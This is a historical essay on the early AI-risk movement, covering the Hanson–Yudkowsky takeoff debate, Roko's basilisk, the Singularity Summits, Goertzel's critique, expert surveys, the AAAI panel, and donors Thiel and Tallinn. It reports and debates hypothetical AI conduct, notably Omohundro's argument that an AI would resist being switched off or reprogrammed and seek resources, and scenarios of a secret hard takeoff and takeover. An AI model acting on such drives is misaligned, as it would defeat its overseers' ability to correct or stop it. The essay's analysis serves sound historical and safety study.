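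They came closer to agreement on speed. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which is at least 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said he had not meant this. He imagined some years of ordinary progress up to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI acquired nanotechnology, and more after that. His argument would work just as well if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. By then they were arguing about secrecy, and readers could at least see what kind of evidence would help.

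Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on which past events to learn from. Hanson looked at the three occasions when growth sped up suddenly and stayed fast: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were spread more evenly each time. Yudkowsky preferred the origin of life and the point at which human design began to replace evolution. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010), he mocked such exchanges as "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison that suits it. Hanson answered in *Foom Debate, Again* (Hanson, 2013) that he claimed only a weak starting estimate from his three cases. He trusted concepts that economists had tested on real growth more than ones invented for the occasion.

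Hanson's rule is sensible where economists have studied something similar. Yudkowsky disputed that they had, because human brains did the inventing in every economy on record. With two examples on one side and three on the other, the choice of examples largely determined the answer.

The failure to agree was awkward for a blog about overcoming bias. A well-known theorem holds that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing, because each treats the other's opinion as evidence. Yudkowsky gave the example of a fair coin that has already landed. You tell me you are 80 per cent sure it came up heads, or odds of 4 to 1. After taking your evidence into account, I answer 25 per cent for heads, or odds of 1 to 3. To move the odds that far, I must have independent evidence favouring tails by 12 to 1, so you should accept my figure. But this works only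 if each of us trusts the other to have weighed the evidence properly. Yudkowsky wrote that once people start arguing about who is more biased, the discussion "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

Hanson and Yudkowsky also wanted different things. Hanson expected values to keep changing as they always had, and could accept a future in which people with many recent copies of themselves were only mildly upset by death. Yudkowsky thought a world in which almost nobody shared our values would contain very little of value. He denied wanting programmers to impose their own values on a Friendly AI, but Hanson still thought many people would see an attempt to build an AI that took over the world as an act of war.

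Yudkowsky and Hanson debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. Before they spoke, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. Hanson had technically won, but at least twenty people had stopped taking a side. He said this was good, because they should be undecided.

That seems about right for 2011. The debate had been useful because it showed which facts would matter. When Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as secrecy and a design that depends on a few crucial choices, Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added more. But they couldn't settle by argument how strong each condition would be for machines that did not exist yet. Some evidence has emerged since, and it doesn't consistently favour either man. In a conversation that Davis recorded in October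 2025, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled that Yudkowsky had recently admitted he was wrong to expect AI to shoot past the human range, since it had stayed near the human level for a while. Hanson had expected emulations of human brains to arrive before other kinds of AI, and they did not.

### Private lists and dangerous ideas

Formal problems were easier to make progress on, because one person could check another's steps. In 2009 Yudkowsky began posting on LessWrong about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He focused on agents that can predict each other or rewrite themselves. The discussion led to a workshop and then to an invitation-only mailing list, where members did much of the network's work on these problems. Ordinary readers saw the results only when a member posted them, so they had no way to judge the work as a whole. When the institute's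 director described the list as home to some of the "most advanced" decision theory in the world, a LessWrong user asked him to stop, and he changed "advanced" to "interesting".

The institute also deliberately withheld research. Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky and three collaborators worked on the mathematics of self-modifying AI but published almost none of it, partly because they feared speeding up AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. This fear follows from the belief in a hard takeoff. If a few deep insights could be enough to build a dangerous machine, publishing one is reckless. On Hanson's view, any single insight matters much less, and secrecy mostly deprives researchers of criticism.

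Yudkowsky also worried about readers' minds, and wrote in 2009 that the idea of Friendly AI carried "risks to mental health". A similar worry led to the best-known case of suppression on LessWrong. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had foreseen it and had not done all they could to bring it about, because the prospect of punishment could make people help sooner. Such a threat works only on people who have heard of it, so by this argument reading the post put the reader in danger. Yudkowsky deleted it, rebuked Roko, and banned the subject for about five years.

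The obvious weakness in the argument is that once the AI exists, punishing people can't change when it was built and would only waste resources. Under some decision theories popular on LessWrong, however, an agent should carry out certain threats and promises after the fact, which is why a few readers took the idea seriously and most outsiders found it absurd. Yudkowsky later said that he had never thought Roko's version worked, and that he had objected to somebody spreading what he believed to be a harmful idea. But the ban also stopped people from posting refutations on the one site where readers needed them, and it made the post famous. When Frank tried to learn the site's jargon in 2013, "Roko's basilisk" was one of the terms he had to decipher.

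The ban covered ideas that Yudkowsky judged could hurt people, but LessWrong did not suppress criticism in general. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell used the site to publish a long case against donating to the institute.

### Inside and outside accounts

In the 2025 conversation, the journalist Cade Metz asked Vassar, Taylor and Davis whether learning to reason better made people worry about AI, or whether people who already worried gathered around Yudkowsky. He had read Davis's diary from 2008, in which Davis described people going from the Overcoming Bias meetup to a group house and talking about whether AI was going to kill everyone.

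Vassar told Metz that he had cause and effect backwards, since these people had been thinking about AI before the essays on rationality. Taylor didn't want to assume that either interest came first. She noted that a standard AI textbook covers probability and the theory of rational choice, so the same students tend to meet both subjects. She also thought the early ban on AI topics had been a good strategy, because it made Yudkowsky look less like a propagandist and more like somebody trying to improve people's thinking. Metz asked whether everyone turned to AI once the ban ended because they were already following Yudkowsky. Davis and Taylor both thought so. Vassar insisted that Yudkowsky had earned his following with arguments anyone could check, but Davis replied that this was no longer the case.

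All three were looking back seventeen years, and Davis and Taylor had become critics of the community's leaders, but the records from the time mostly fit their accounts. The diary shows that some of the first people to attend were already preoccupied with AI, and at least one early commenter had come because of it. The 2013 survey shows that a larger audience read the essays without putting AI first. So the blogs probably did more to attract people who were open to the worry, and give them a common vocabulary, than to convert people who were not.

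Metz tended to compare the community to a religion. Davis agreed that its members' arguments over what Yudkowsky's essays really meant resembled religious ones. But he thought the comparison failed to explain why Yudkowsky had built a movement when Ray Kurzweil, whose promises of immortality sound far more religious, had not. Davis thought programmers found the essays credible because they already trusted the language of science and probability. This seems partly right, although Yudkowsky also set out to build a community.

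Frank had come as a sceptic in 2013. He had tried to read LessWrong and found it "written as if for aliens". He attributed the institute's support as much to Yudkowsky's skill with words as to technical ability, and pointed out that AI researchers did not agree that an intelligence explosion was possible or that a team of rationalists was the best defence. At a CFAR workshop in Berkeley he saw real interest in new ideas and people's joy at meeting their peers after years of isolation, but he also found the group insular and noticed that almost everyone disliked talking about politics. Vassar told him that people there changed their minds in conversation, which "never happens anywhere else". Frank thought that this kind of rationalism was a failure of imagination.

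Frank did meet someone who seemed to have accepted the argument against his instincts. Benja, a German student at the University of Bristol, admitted that part of him still thought it was "crazy talk", but said the probabilities had persuaded him. He gave humanity only about a 30 per cent chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion. One of Frank's roommates at the workshop, a Google scientist who had come on a whim, worked on neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems. He told Frank that the others were the nicest people you could meet, but then wondered whether effective, rational people would be there at all.

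## Conferences that brought enthusiasts and AI researchers together, 2006 to 2012

The Singularity Institute held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012. In the same period, Ben Goertzel ran conferences for people trying to build AGI, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held smaller academic meetings. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading professional society in the field, asked a panel of well-known researchers what they thought of concerns about AI risk. Opinion on the risk varied greatly between these meetings, depending on who attended.

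### The Singularity Summits

MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names the institute, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel as the founders of the series. The first Summit, on 13 May 2006, was formally a Stanford University event, hosted by the university's Symbolic Systems Program. *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, called the institute the principal driving force. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, emailed to point out that the institute was only a co-sponsor. He probably had good reason to correct this, since a Stanford event looked more respectable than one run by a small nonprofit.

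Admission to the Singularity Summit at Stanford was free. The organisers filled more than 1,800 seats and had another 1,000 people on the waiting list, according to a blogger quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. Kurzweil gave the keynote and was probably the main attraction, having published *The Singularity Is Near* the year before. Afterwards the speakers, the press and friends of the institute went to a private reception.

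The programme of the Singularity Summit at Stanford mixed hope with warning. Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. In the release, Nick Bostrom asked whether superintelligence would help to reduce existential risks such as war with advanced nanotechnology. Kurzweil asked whether the takeoff would be soft or hard, and how people would stay in control. A reader of the release could easily have seen AI as a remedy for existential risk rather than a source of it.

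The institute charged only $50 for the second Summit, in San Francisco, to attract a large audience (Emerson, 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*). A journalist who was there estimated that about 600 people came. Bailey (2007) described real disagreement among the speakers in his *Reason* magazine article, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general was speeding up. He pointed out that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that he meant information technology, and that output figures miss how much better the products have become. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, wrongly predicted that AI would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years",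 and quite likely in less than five.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the talk that mattered most to the later field. He argued that a self-improving AI would come to behave like the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, and that such an agent would develop certain drives almost whatever its goal was. It would use its resources efficiently and try to get more of them, because more resources help with nearly any goal. It would protect itself and its goal, because it couldn't achieve its current goal if someone switched it off or reprogrammed it. It would also look for new ways to satisfy its goal. This argument generalised the paperclip story, though it too assumes a machine that consistently maximises something. As a remedy, Omohundro proposed teaching AIs our highest values, such as love and compassion. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine which values the ancient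 Greeks would have taught their AIs, and suggested that machines built on those values would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery.

Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the 2009 Summit at the 92nd Street Y in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498, about ten times the 2007 price. At full price, 800 tickets would have brought in almost $400,000 before venue costs, though speakers and press presumably got in free. Forbes also reported that Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000.

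Audience members had different worries. Thiel asked them to choose the greatest of seven threats, among them Iranian nuclear weapons, global warming, unfriendly robots, and the Singularity "not happening soon enough". The blogger who described this in *Singularity Summit Coverage*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, raised a hand for the last one in all seriousness. A more hostile observer, writing for The New Atlantis (2009), watched Thiel, Yudkowsky and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey discuss how each had decided to change the world. The observer found Yudkowsky condescending and Thiel the most charming, and thought the audience seemed uncomfortable with Yudkowsky. In another post, The New Atlantis complained that the talks were too short for their technical detail and that many had little to do with the Singularity.

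The Summits were probably not a very efficient way to persuade people, but they were better for introductions. In 2010 the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both gave talks and used the occasion to reach Thiel. Legg also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who took the risk from AI seriously but doubted the institute, announced in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he would attend to learn more. The wide programme helped, because someone who would never have paid to hear a weekend of talks on Friendly AI might well come for Kurzweil or, in later years, for Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman.

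The institute was also spending its effort on the Summit, an event loosely connected to its purpose. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation. One supporter quoted in Timelines welcomed the sale because the Summit "was always off-topic".

### The AGI conferences

Goertzel founded the AGI conference series for researchers who wanted to return to AI's original aim of general intelligence, and it had reached its fifth annual meeting by December 2012. Most participants did technical work and already believed that AGI was possible. The institute therefore did not have to argue that point first, but it was telling them that their life's work might kill everyone.

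Goertzel was an unusual critic because he had been on the institute's staff list. He held the title of director of research from 2007 until 2010, but he directed only OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build an AGI. The institute and his own company had jointly funded the project, but the institute lost interest in it after Michael Vassar took over as president. When Goertzel later blogged about his progress, many commenters told him they hoped he would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One compared going ahead without being certain of safety to "committing the Holocaust".

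His answer was a long essay in 2010, which IEET reposted. Goertzel accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity. What he rejected was the "Scary Idea" that anyone who built advanced AGI without a proof of its safety would very probably do so. He complained that he had never seen the argument for this set out in one place, and so he assembled it himself:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
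2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon end up with no respect for ours.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from a design without proven safety will probably end badly for us.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if you accepted the premises, and he found the first one reasonably plausible. But engineers don't draw minds at random, so the first premise matters only if they are likely to miss their target, which the second premise is supposed to show. Goertzel doubted the second premise because human values had changed throughout history and already took many forms, which suggested to him that they were robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that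 level to be gradual. He didn't think anyone could estimate the odds in the fourth premise before there were early AGIs to experiment on.

He also doubted that anyone could supply the proof. A proof about a physical machine relies on our current understanding of physics, which may change. Nobody knew how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a mathematical goal. And he suspected that any general intelligence running on a realistic amount of computing power would be partly unpredictable. He proposed to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics and abilities, and then let humanity decide what to do next, which might include a pause. He added that people were meanwhile dying of diseases that AGI could help to cure.

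Supporters of the institute replied online within days. Some thought Goertzel had misread the second premise. They saw the main danger as programmers failing to put human-like values into the machine in the first place, because they underestimated how complicated those values are, rather than the values drifting later. One compared it to ordinary software, which nearly always goes wrong in situations nobody has tested. Others agreed with his complaint that no single document set out the whole argument, and said the institute should write one. A commenter who had talked to both men at a Summit reception sided with Goertzel, and attributed this to working on how to build AI rather than on philosophical puzzles about it.

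The institute's next director, Luke Muehlhauser, took up the disagreement directly in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He began by listing things he and Goertzel both believed, such as that humanity was on a risky course in general. Goertzel returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review of books by Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

Goertzel's plan has held up in one respect, since much of today's safety research consists of building systems and then testing how they behave. But the plan works only if early systems are too weak to do irreversible harm and their behaviour in tests is a good guide to what stronger systems will do. Those were the points in dispute, and neither side had evidence about them in 2010. Goertzel had a stronger argument when he said that showing a disaster to be possible is very different from showing it to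 be likely. The institute's supporters could answer that even a modest chance of extinction was bad enough. That justifies research and caution, but not telling someone that he is about to kill everybody.

### The Oxford meetings

Goertzel named Bostrom among the well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. The following January, Bostrom gave a talk in Oxford called "Superintelligence: The Control Problem".

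Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute gave concern about AI risk a university setting, and at first presented AI as one danger among many. Its July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks covered nuclear terrorism, pandemics, asteroids, supernovas and climate change (Oxford Martin School, *Conference*). *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal survey of participants. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. Superintelligent AI and molecular nanotechnology weapons were rated the most likely causes, at 5 per cent each, ahead of all wars (4 per cent), an engineered pandemic (2 per cent) and nuclear war (1 per cent).

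Participants thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill a billion people was the same as their median estimate for extinction, which suggests they expected a disaster of that size to leave no survivors. The report doesn't give the number of people who answered, and it excludes blank answers. If some of those meant zero, excluding them would push the medians up.

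In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute held its Winter Intelligence conference, which brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk closer together. The programme lists a talk by Bostrom on the Sunday afternoon, followed by Hassabis on how to build AGI by combining neuroscience with machine learning. Yudkowsky closed the day with "Friendly AI: Why It's Not That Simple", and there was a dinner for the speakers. On the Monday a smaller group met in a boardroom at the Ashmolean Museum to critique about 125 pages of Bostrom's manuscript on the intelligence explosion, which they had to read beforehand. The manuscript became *Superintelligence*, published three years later.

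Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported a poll of the conference's attendees in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. Thirty-five people, about 41 per cent of those present, estimated when a machine would be able to replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, assuming that no global catastrophe intervened. Their median dates were 2028 for a 10 per cent chance, 2050 for an even chance and 2150 for a 90 per cent chance. Many individual respondents gave high probabilities to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Respondents also gave a median probability of 64.5 per cent that IBM's Watson would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* a month later, which it did.

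### Who answered the surveys

The most widely quoted survey of the period came from the same circle. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), participants in the AGI conference at Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) replied.

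| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year, 10% chance | Median year, 50% chance | Median year, 90% chance | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| AGI conference | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
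| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

Two-thirds of the replies to the survey came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised. The AGI group alone supplied 42 per cent of the replies, and its members had chosen to work on AGI or at least to spend several days discussing it. Their median date was 2040, the same as the overall median, while the most-cited authors' was 2050. The groups differed much more about danger. On average, the AGI group gave a 36 per cent chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad, and the most-cited authors gave 21 per cent. The published summary gives "about one in three" for experts as a whole and presents this as a forecast about superintelligence, although the question was about machines that can do most human jobs.

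People who think it foolish to ask when AI will arrive tend not to answer surveys about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias by writing personally to 28 people who hadn't replied, and got three answers. They found no sign in these that the other non-respondents expected AI later, but three answers are too few to show much. An earlier poll suggests how much the results depend on who is asked. At a 2006 Dartmouth conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent of 123 respondents thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said they never would.

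Even the experts who agreed to answer had little idea which methods would work. When asked which approaches might contribute most, 48 per cent chose cognitive science and 40 per cent chose neural networks, which later prevailed.

Later surveys drew on much larger groups without ties to these conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in 2016. Their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within about 45 years. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 replies, that date had moved up to 2047. In both surveys the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A median isn't strictly comparable with the averages in the table, but the results show that the worry extended beyond people who attended conferences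 about AI risk.

### The AAAI panel

AI researchers had examined the matter in 2008 and 2009, well before most of these surveys. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The panel's remit, which AAAI still publishes, mentions I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge and included a "review and response to concerns about the potential for loss of human control". The panel had 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. They conferred by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, in California. Molecular biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA there in 1975.

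The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the situations very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium, soon after they had learned to alter genes, while AI researchers openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing. The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

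The same group also recommended research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to minimise surprises. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. Both sceptics and Yudkowsky could support all of these proposals.

The other two groups dealt with nearer-term problems, and much of what they wrote now looks far-sighted. They wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties and hand control back to people smoothly. They warned that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to make malware that learned about its targets for a long time before acting. They asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake, and how machines that appear to care about people would affect them.

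Researchers had not always been so calm about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near AI. About half of those who answered a question about this risk called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

### Why the panel and the Summits had so little effect on each other

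Hardly anyone took part in both the panel and the Summits. Of the panel's 25 members, only Sebastian Thrun, then head of Stanford's AI laboratory, appears in the Summits' lists of talks, and he spoke in 2006 about autonomous cars. Nobody from the Singularity Institute sat on the panel. The institute did invite sceptics such as Norvig and Rodney Brooks to speak, and Goertzel praised it for that, but a short talk to a paying audience of enthusiasts is a poor way to settle a technical disagreement.

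The panel also criticised a weaker version of the worry. Its report discusses Kurzweil's utopia, films about rebellious robots and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. It does not mention Omohundro, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who had argued that a machine could be dangerous without rebelling. Doubts about a sudden explosion of intelligence make the problem less urgent but do not answer that argument. The Summits may have worsened the confusion between the two versions, because Kurzweil was their best-known speaker, and a researcher who knew them only from the press would have associated the institute with his predictions.

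Neither side had written down its reasons in a form that the other could check. The interim report states the panel's scepticism but gives little of the reasoning behind it. LessWrong's readers overlooked it when it appeared, and one who later found it through another website complained of finding nothing that justified its position. Goertzel had made much the same complaint about the institute. As with the mailing lists, academics gained nothing professionally by working through the institute's writings, and the institute could find the converts and donors it wanted without AAAI's approval.

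The panel presented its findings in a one-hour session at a major AI conference in Pasadena in July 2009, according to the conference programme (IJCAI, 2009). Work by enthusiasts and professionals eventually appeared in the same book when *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the panel's report, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), alongside chapters by the institute's researchers. The panel had a more lasting effect inside the profession. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the long-running project of that name back to the panel.

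In the slides for his talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason he gave was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)".

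## Donors persuaded in person: Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn

The Singularity Institute could operate without the approval of AI researchers, but it needed donors to pay its staff. Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel supported it at the start. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook, later became its most important donor. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, began donating around 2009. Neither Thiel nor Tallinn worked in AI. Both had made fortunes from software and wanted to spend some of the money on something important that other people were ignoring.

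### What Thiel believed

Thiel met Yudkowsky at a Foresight Institute dinner in 2005, and they shared more meals afterwards. Thiel has dated his interest in the subject to about 2003, so the dinner may have introduced him to someone worth backing rather than to a new idea. By September 2007 he was both an adviser and a donor to the Singularity Institute. That year's Singularity Summit opened with a party for about a hundred people at his house in San Francisco.

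Because dinners leave few records, the best evidence from the time of what Thiel believed is an interview he gave between sessions of the 2007 Summit, Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He called the institute "a group of really smart people working on an important problem", and said he gave to causes that no market would pay for. He looked for work that might take 20 to 40 years, too long for a company, and that was too unconventional for governments and universities. Research on ageing also met these criteria, and in 2006 he had pledged a $3.5 million matching grant to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports it. Forbes put his gifts to the institute by 2009 at just over $100,000, which suggests that he cared a good deal more about ageing.

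Thiel refused to put a probability on the Singularity and said only that the potential was there. He thought it might come from computers, biotechnology or nanotechnology, and that AI might be centuries away if chips stopped improving. He compared it to the prospect of a communist revolution at the start of the twentieth century, when nobody could have calculated the odds but people would have done well to worry.

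Thiel was much surer about what to do. When the interviewer raised Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research, Thiel called it "not even wrong". He argued that if virtuous people stopped, evil people would carry on, and that only a totalitarian world state could stop everyone. He wanted free countries to "hit the accelerator really hard". This is a fair objection to a ban in one country, but it only bears on who should build the technology. It doesn't help if the builders can't control what they have built, which was the problem Yudkowsky's whole case for Friendly AI was about.

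Thiel accepted that machines might come to surpass people and that this could go badly, but he did not think it was close and did not want anyone to slow down. His views had changed little by the time he was promoting his book *Zero to One*. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* transcribes his answer when asked whether he was as afraid as Elon Musk. He compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing, when we would first ask whether they were friendly, not what they would do to the economy. He still thought it unlikely to happen soon, but he called it probably the one worrying area of technology, because nobody had "a clue as to how to make it friendly".

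Thiel thought he had been funding people who would build AGI, but he later came to feel that the institute had changed sides. In a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed in *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he said it had pushed an "accelerationist utopian" kind of technology and had wanted faster progress, with a little care. When he got back in touch with people there around 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard, and he felt that the mood had gone from transhumanist to "Luddite". According to COSM, he had told much the same story in November 2021, when he recalled realising that these people "don't actually want any of this stuff to happen anymore".

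Thiel had only partly misunderstood them. Until 2006 the institute officially aimed to build a self-improving AI, so he was right about the organisation he first supported. Even in early 2011 its staff said they were laying the groundwork for a team that would build a Friendly AI. But by 2004 Yudkowsky was mainly worried about the danger. In the Oxford talk, Thiel remembered people saying around 2003 that a machine as clever as a person would be dangerous and that making it friendly would take hard work. He seems to have heard this as a sensible precaution within an exciting project, while Yudkowsky had come to see it as the project itself.

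The two readings could coexist for years because the institute was nowhere near building anything. A donor who wanted Friendly AI soon could fund the same theoretical work that a theorist did to make it safe. Thiel's complaint doesn't show that he had come to think the danger was imaginary. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) records him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that year that he liked neither effective altruists nor Luddites, but that "this time around they are winning the arguments".

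### How Tallinn tested the argument

Tallinn was persuaded mostly by reading. In an interview on the podcast Manifold in April 2026, he recalled finding Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, when he was still at Skype and wondering what to do next. The essays were scattered among Robin Hanson's posts on Overcoming Bias and full of cryptic links, so Tallinn wrote a program that collected them, put them in chronological order and showed him which links to click. It also cut off each comment thread at the point where Yudkowsky stopped replying.

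The program must have saved a lot of time, but it was a risky way to read a controversial argument. If Yudkowsky had no answer to an objection and let it drop, the program hid whatever came next. It also gathered Yudkowsky's posts but not those of Hanson, the most careful critic of a hard takeoff. Tallinn may well have read Hanson separately.

Tallinn gave a slightly different date around 2015, when he told Edge that he had started reading Yudkowsky during a 2009 lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new owners. He was on the founders' side, so the lawsuit kept him away from his daily work. The two recollections, given about a decade apart, differ by a year or two, but both put his first meeting with Yudkowsky in 2009.

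I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion persuaded Tallinn. He said in *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat* (2018) that Yudkowsky had put it very clearly. He wrote to Yudkowsky, introducing himself as "one of the founding engineers of skype" and agreeing that preparing for superhuman AI was among humanity's top tasks. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* quotes the email and describes the meeting that followed. On his next trip to California, Tallinn talked with Yudkowsky for four hours at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, near San Francisco. Yudkowsky remembered him as one of the rare people who "genuinely understood" the details. Afterwards Tallinn wrote the institute a cheque for $5,000.

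The email shows that he already agreed with the main claim before they met. The meeting seems to have changed what he did about it. He said he was "sold" on the idea that he had to do something.

In early 2011, staff at the institute told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell that Tallinn had then spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good intellectual rebuttal to the argument and had not found one. The staff had an interest in making the search sound thorough, but their account fits Tallinn's own description of how he works. He treats an argument like a program and looks for a bug in it, and if he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability.

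Few donors check an argument this thoroughly, and the result is some evidence in its favor. If AI researchers had known a simple reason why the argument failed, a well-connected engineer who asked around for several days would probably have heard it. But he would also have heard no good objection if they had never thought about the argument. Tallinn said in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021) that researchers in those days were "very dismissive" of the danger. People who dismiss an idea have usually not worked out what is wrong with it, and they are unlikely to do so in a casual conversation with a stranger. Karnofsky made a similar point to the institute, saying that he had seen few knockdown answers to its arguments, but that this might be because the best-qualified people were more or less ignoring it.

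The search could also have missed critics who lived elsewhere. Hanson taught in Virginia and Bill Hibbard worked in Wisconsin, and both had written detailed objections. A more serious problem is that some objections aren't about bugs in the argument. Goertzel, for instance, had questioned how likely a disaster was, and you can check every step of an argument without learning that likelihood.

Tallinn said that programming had taught him humility, because you feel sure your code will work, then you run it and it doesn't. Such tests are a good reason to trust programmers about programs, but nobody could test the argument about superintelligence by running it.

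Tallinn's search for flaws in the idea also didn't establish whether the institute was the right place to send money. Finding flaws in the organisation would have required different questions, such as what its researchers had achieved and who had checked their work. Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but doubted that this team could do much about it, and he and Tallinn later debated this.

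### Why people listened to a Skype engineer

Tallinn decided early on that his reputation might be as useful as his money. He told Edge that he couldn't make much difference to inequality or global warming, but that existential risk was "massively underappreciated" and he could lend it credibility. He learned the arguments, put them into his own words and gave talks. In 2018 he described this as attaching his "brand" to claims that he believed but that people would not otherwise take seriously.

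Tallinn's reputation in software was especially persuasive to academics. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, once shared a taxi with him. In an essay on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Price wrote that he would not have been surprised to hear such fears about AI from the driver, but Tallinn had spent his career with computers. When Price took him to dinner at Trinity College, colleagues queued up to shake his hand. Tallinn recalls Price saying that he had heard the arguments many times before, but began to take them seriously only when they came from someone with a practical reputation in software.

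This was a good reason up to a point. Tallinn's career showed that he could follow a technical argument, and he had nothing obvious to gain by frightening people. A philosopher with no time to read hundreds of blog posts could reasonably take his interest as a sign that they were worth reading. But building Skype, a program for making calls between computers, gave Tallinn no special knowledge of how machine intelligence would develop. He had also got the argument from Yudkowsky, so his agreement was only partly independent support for it.

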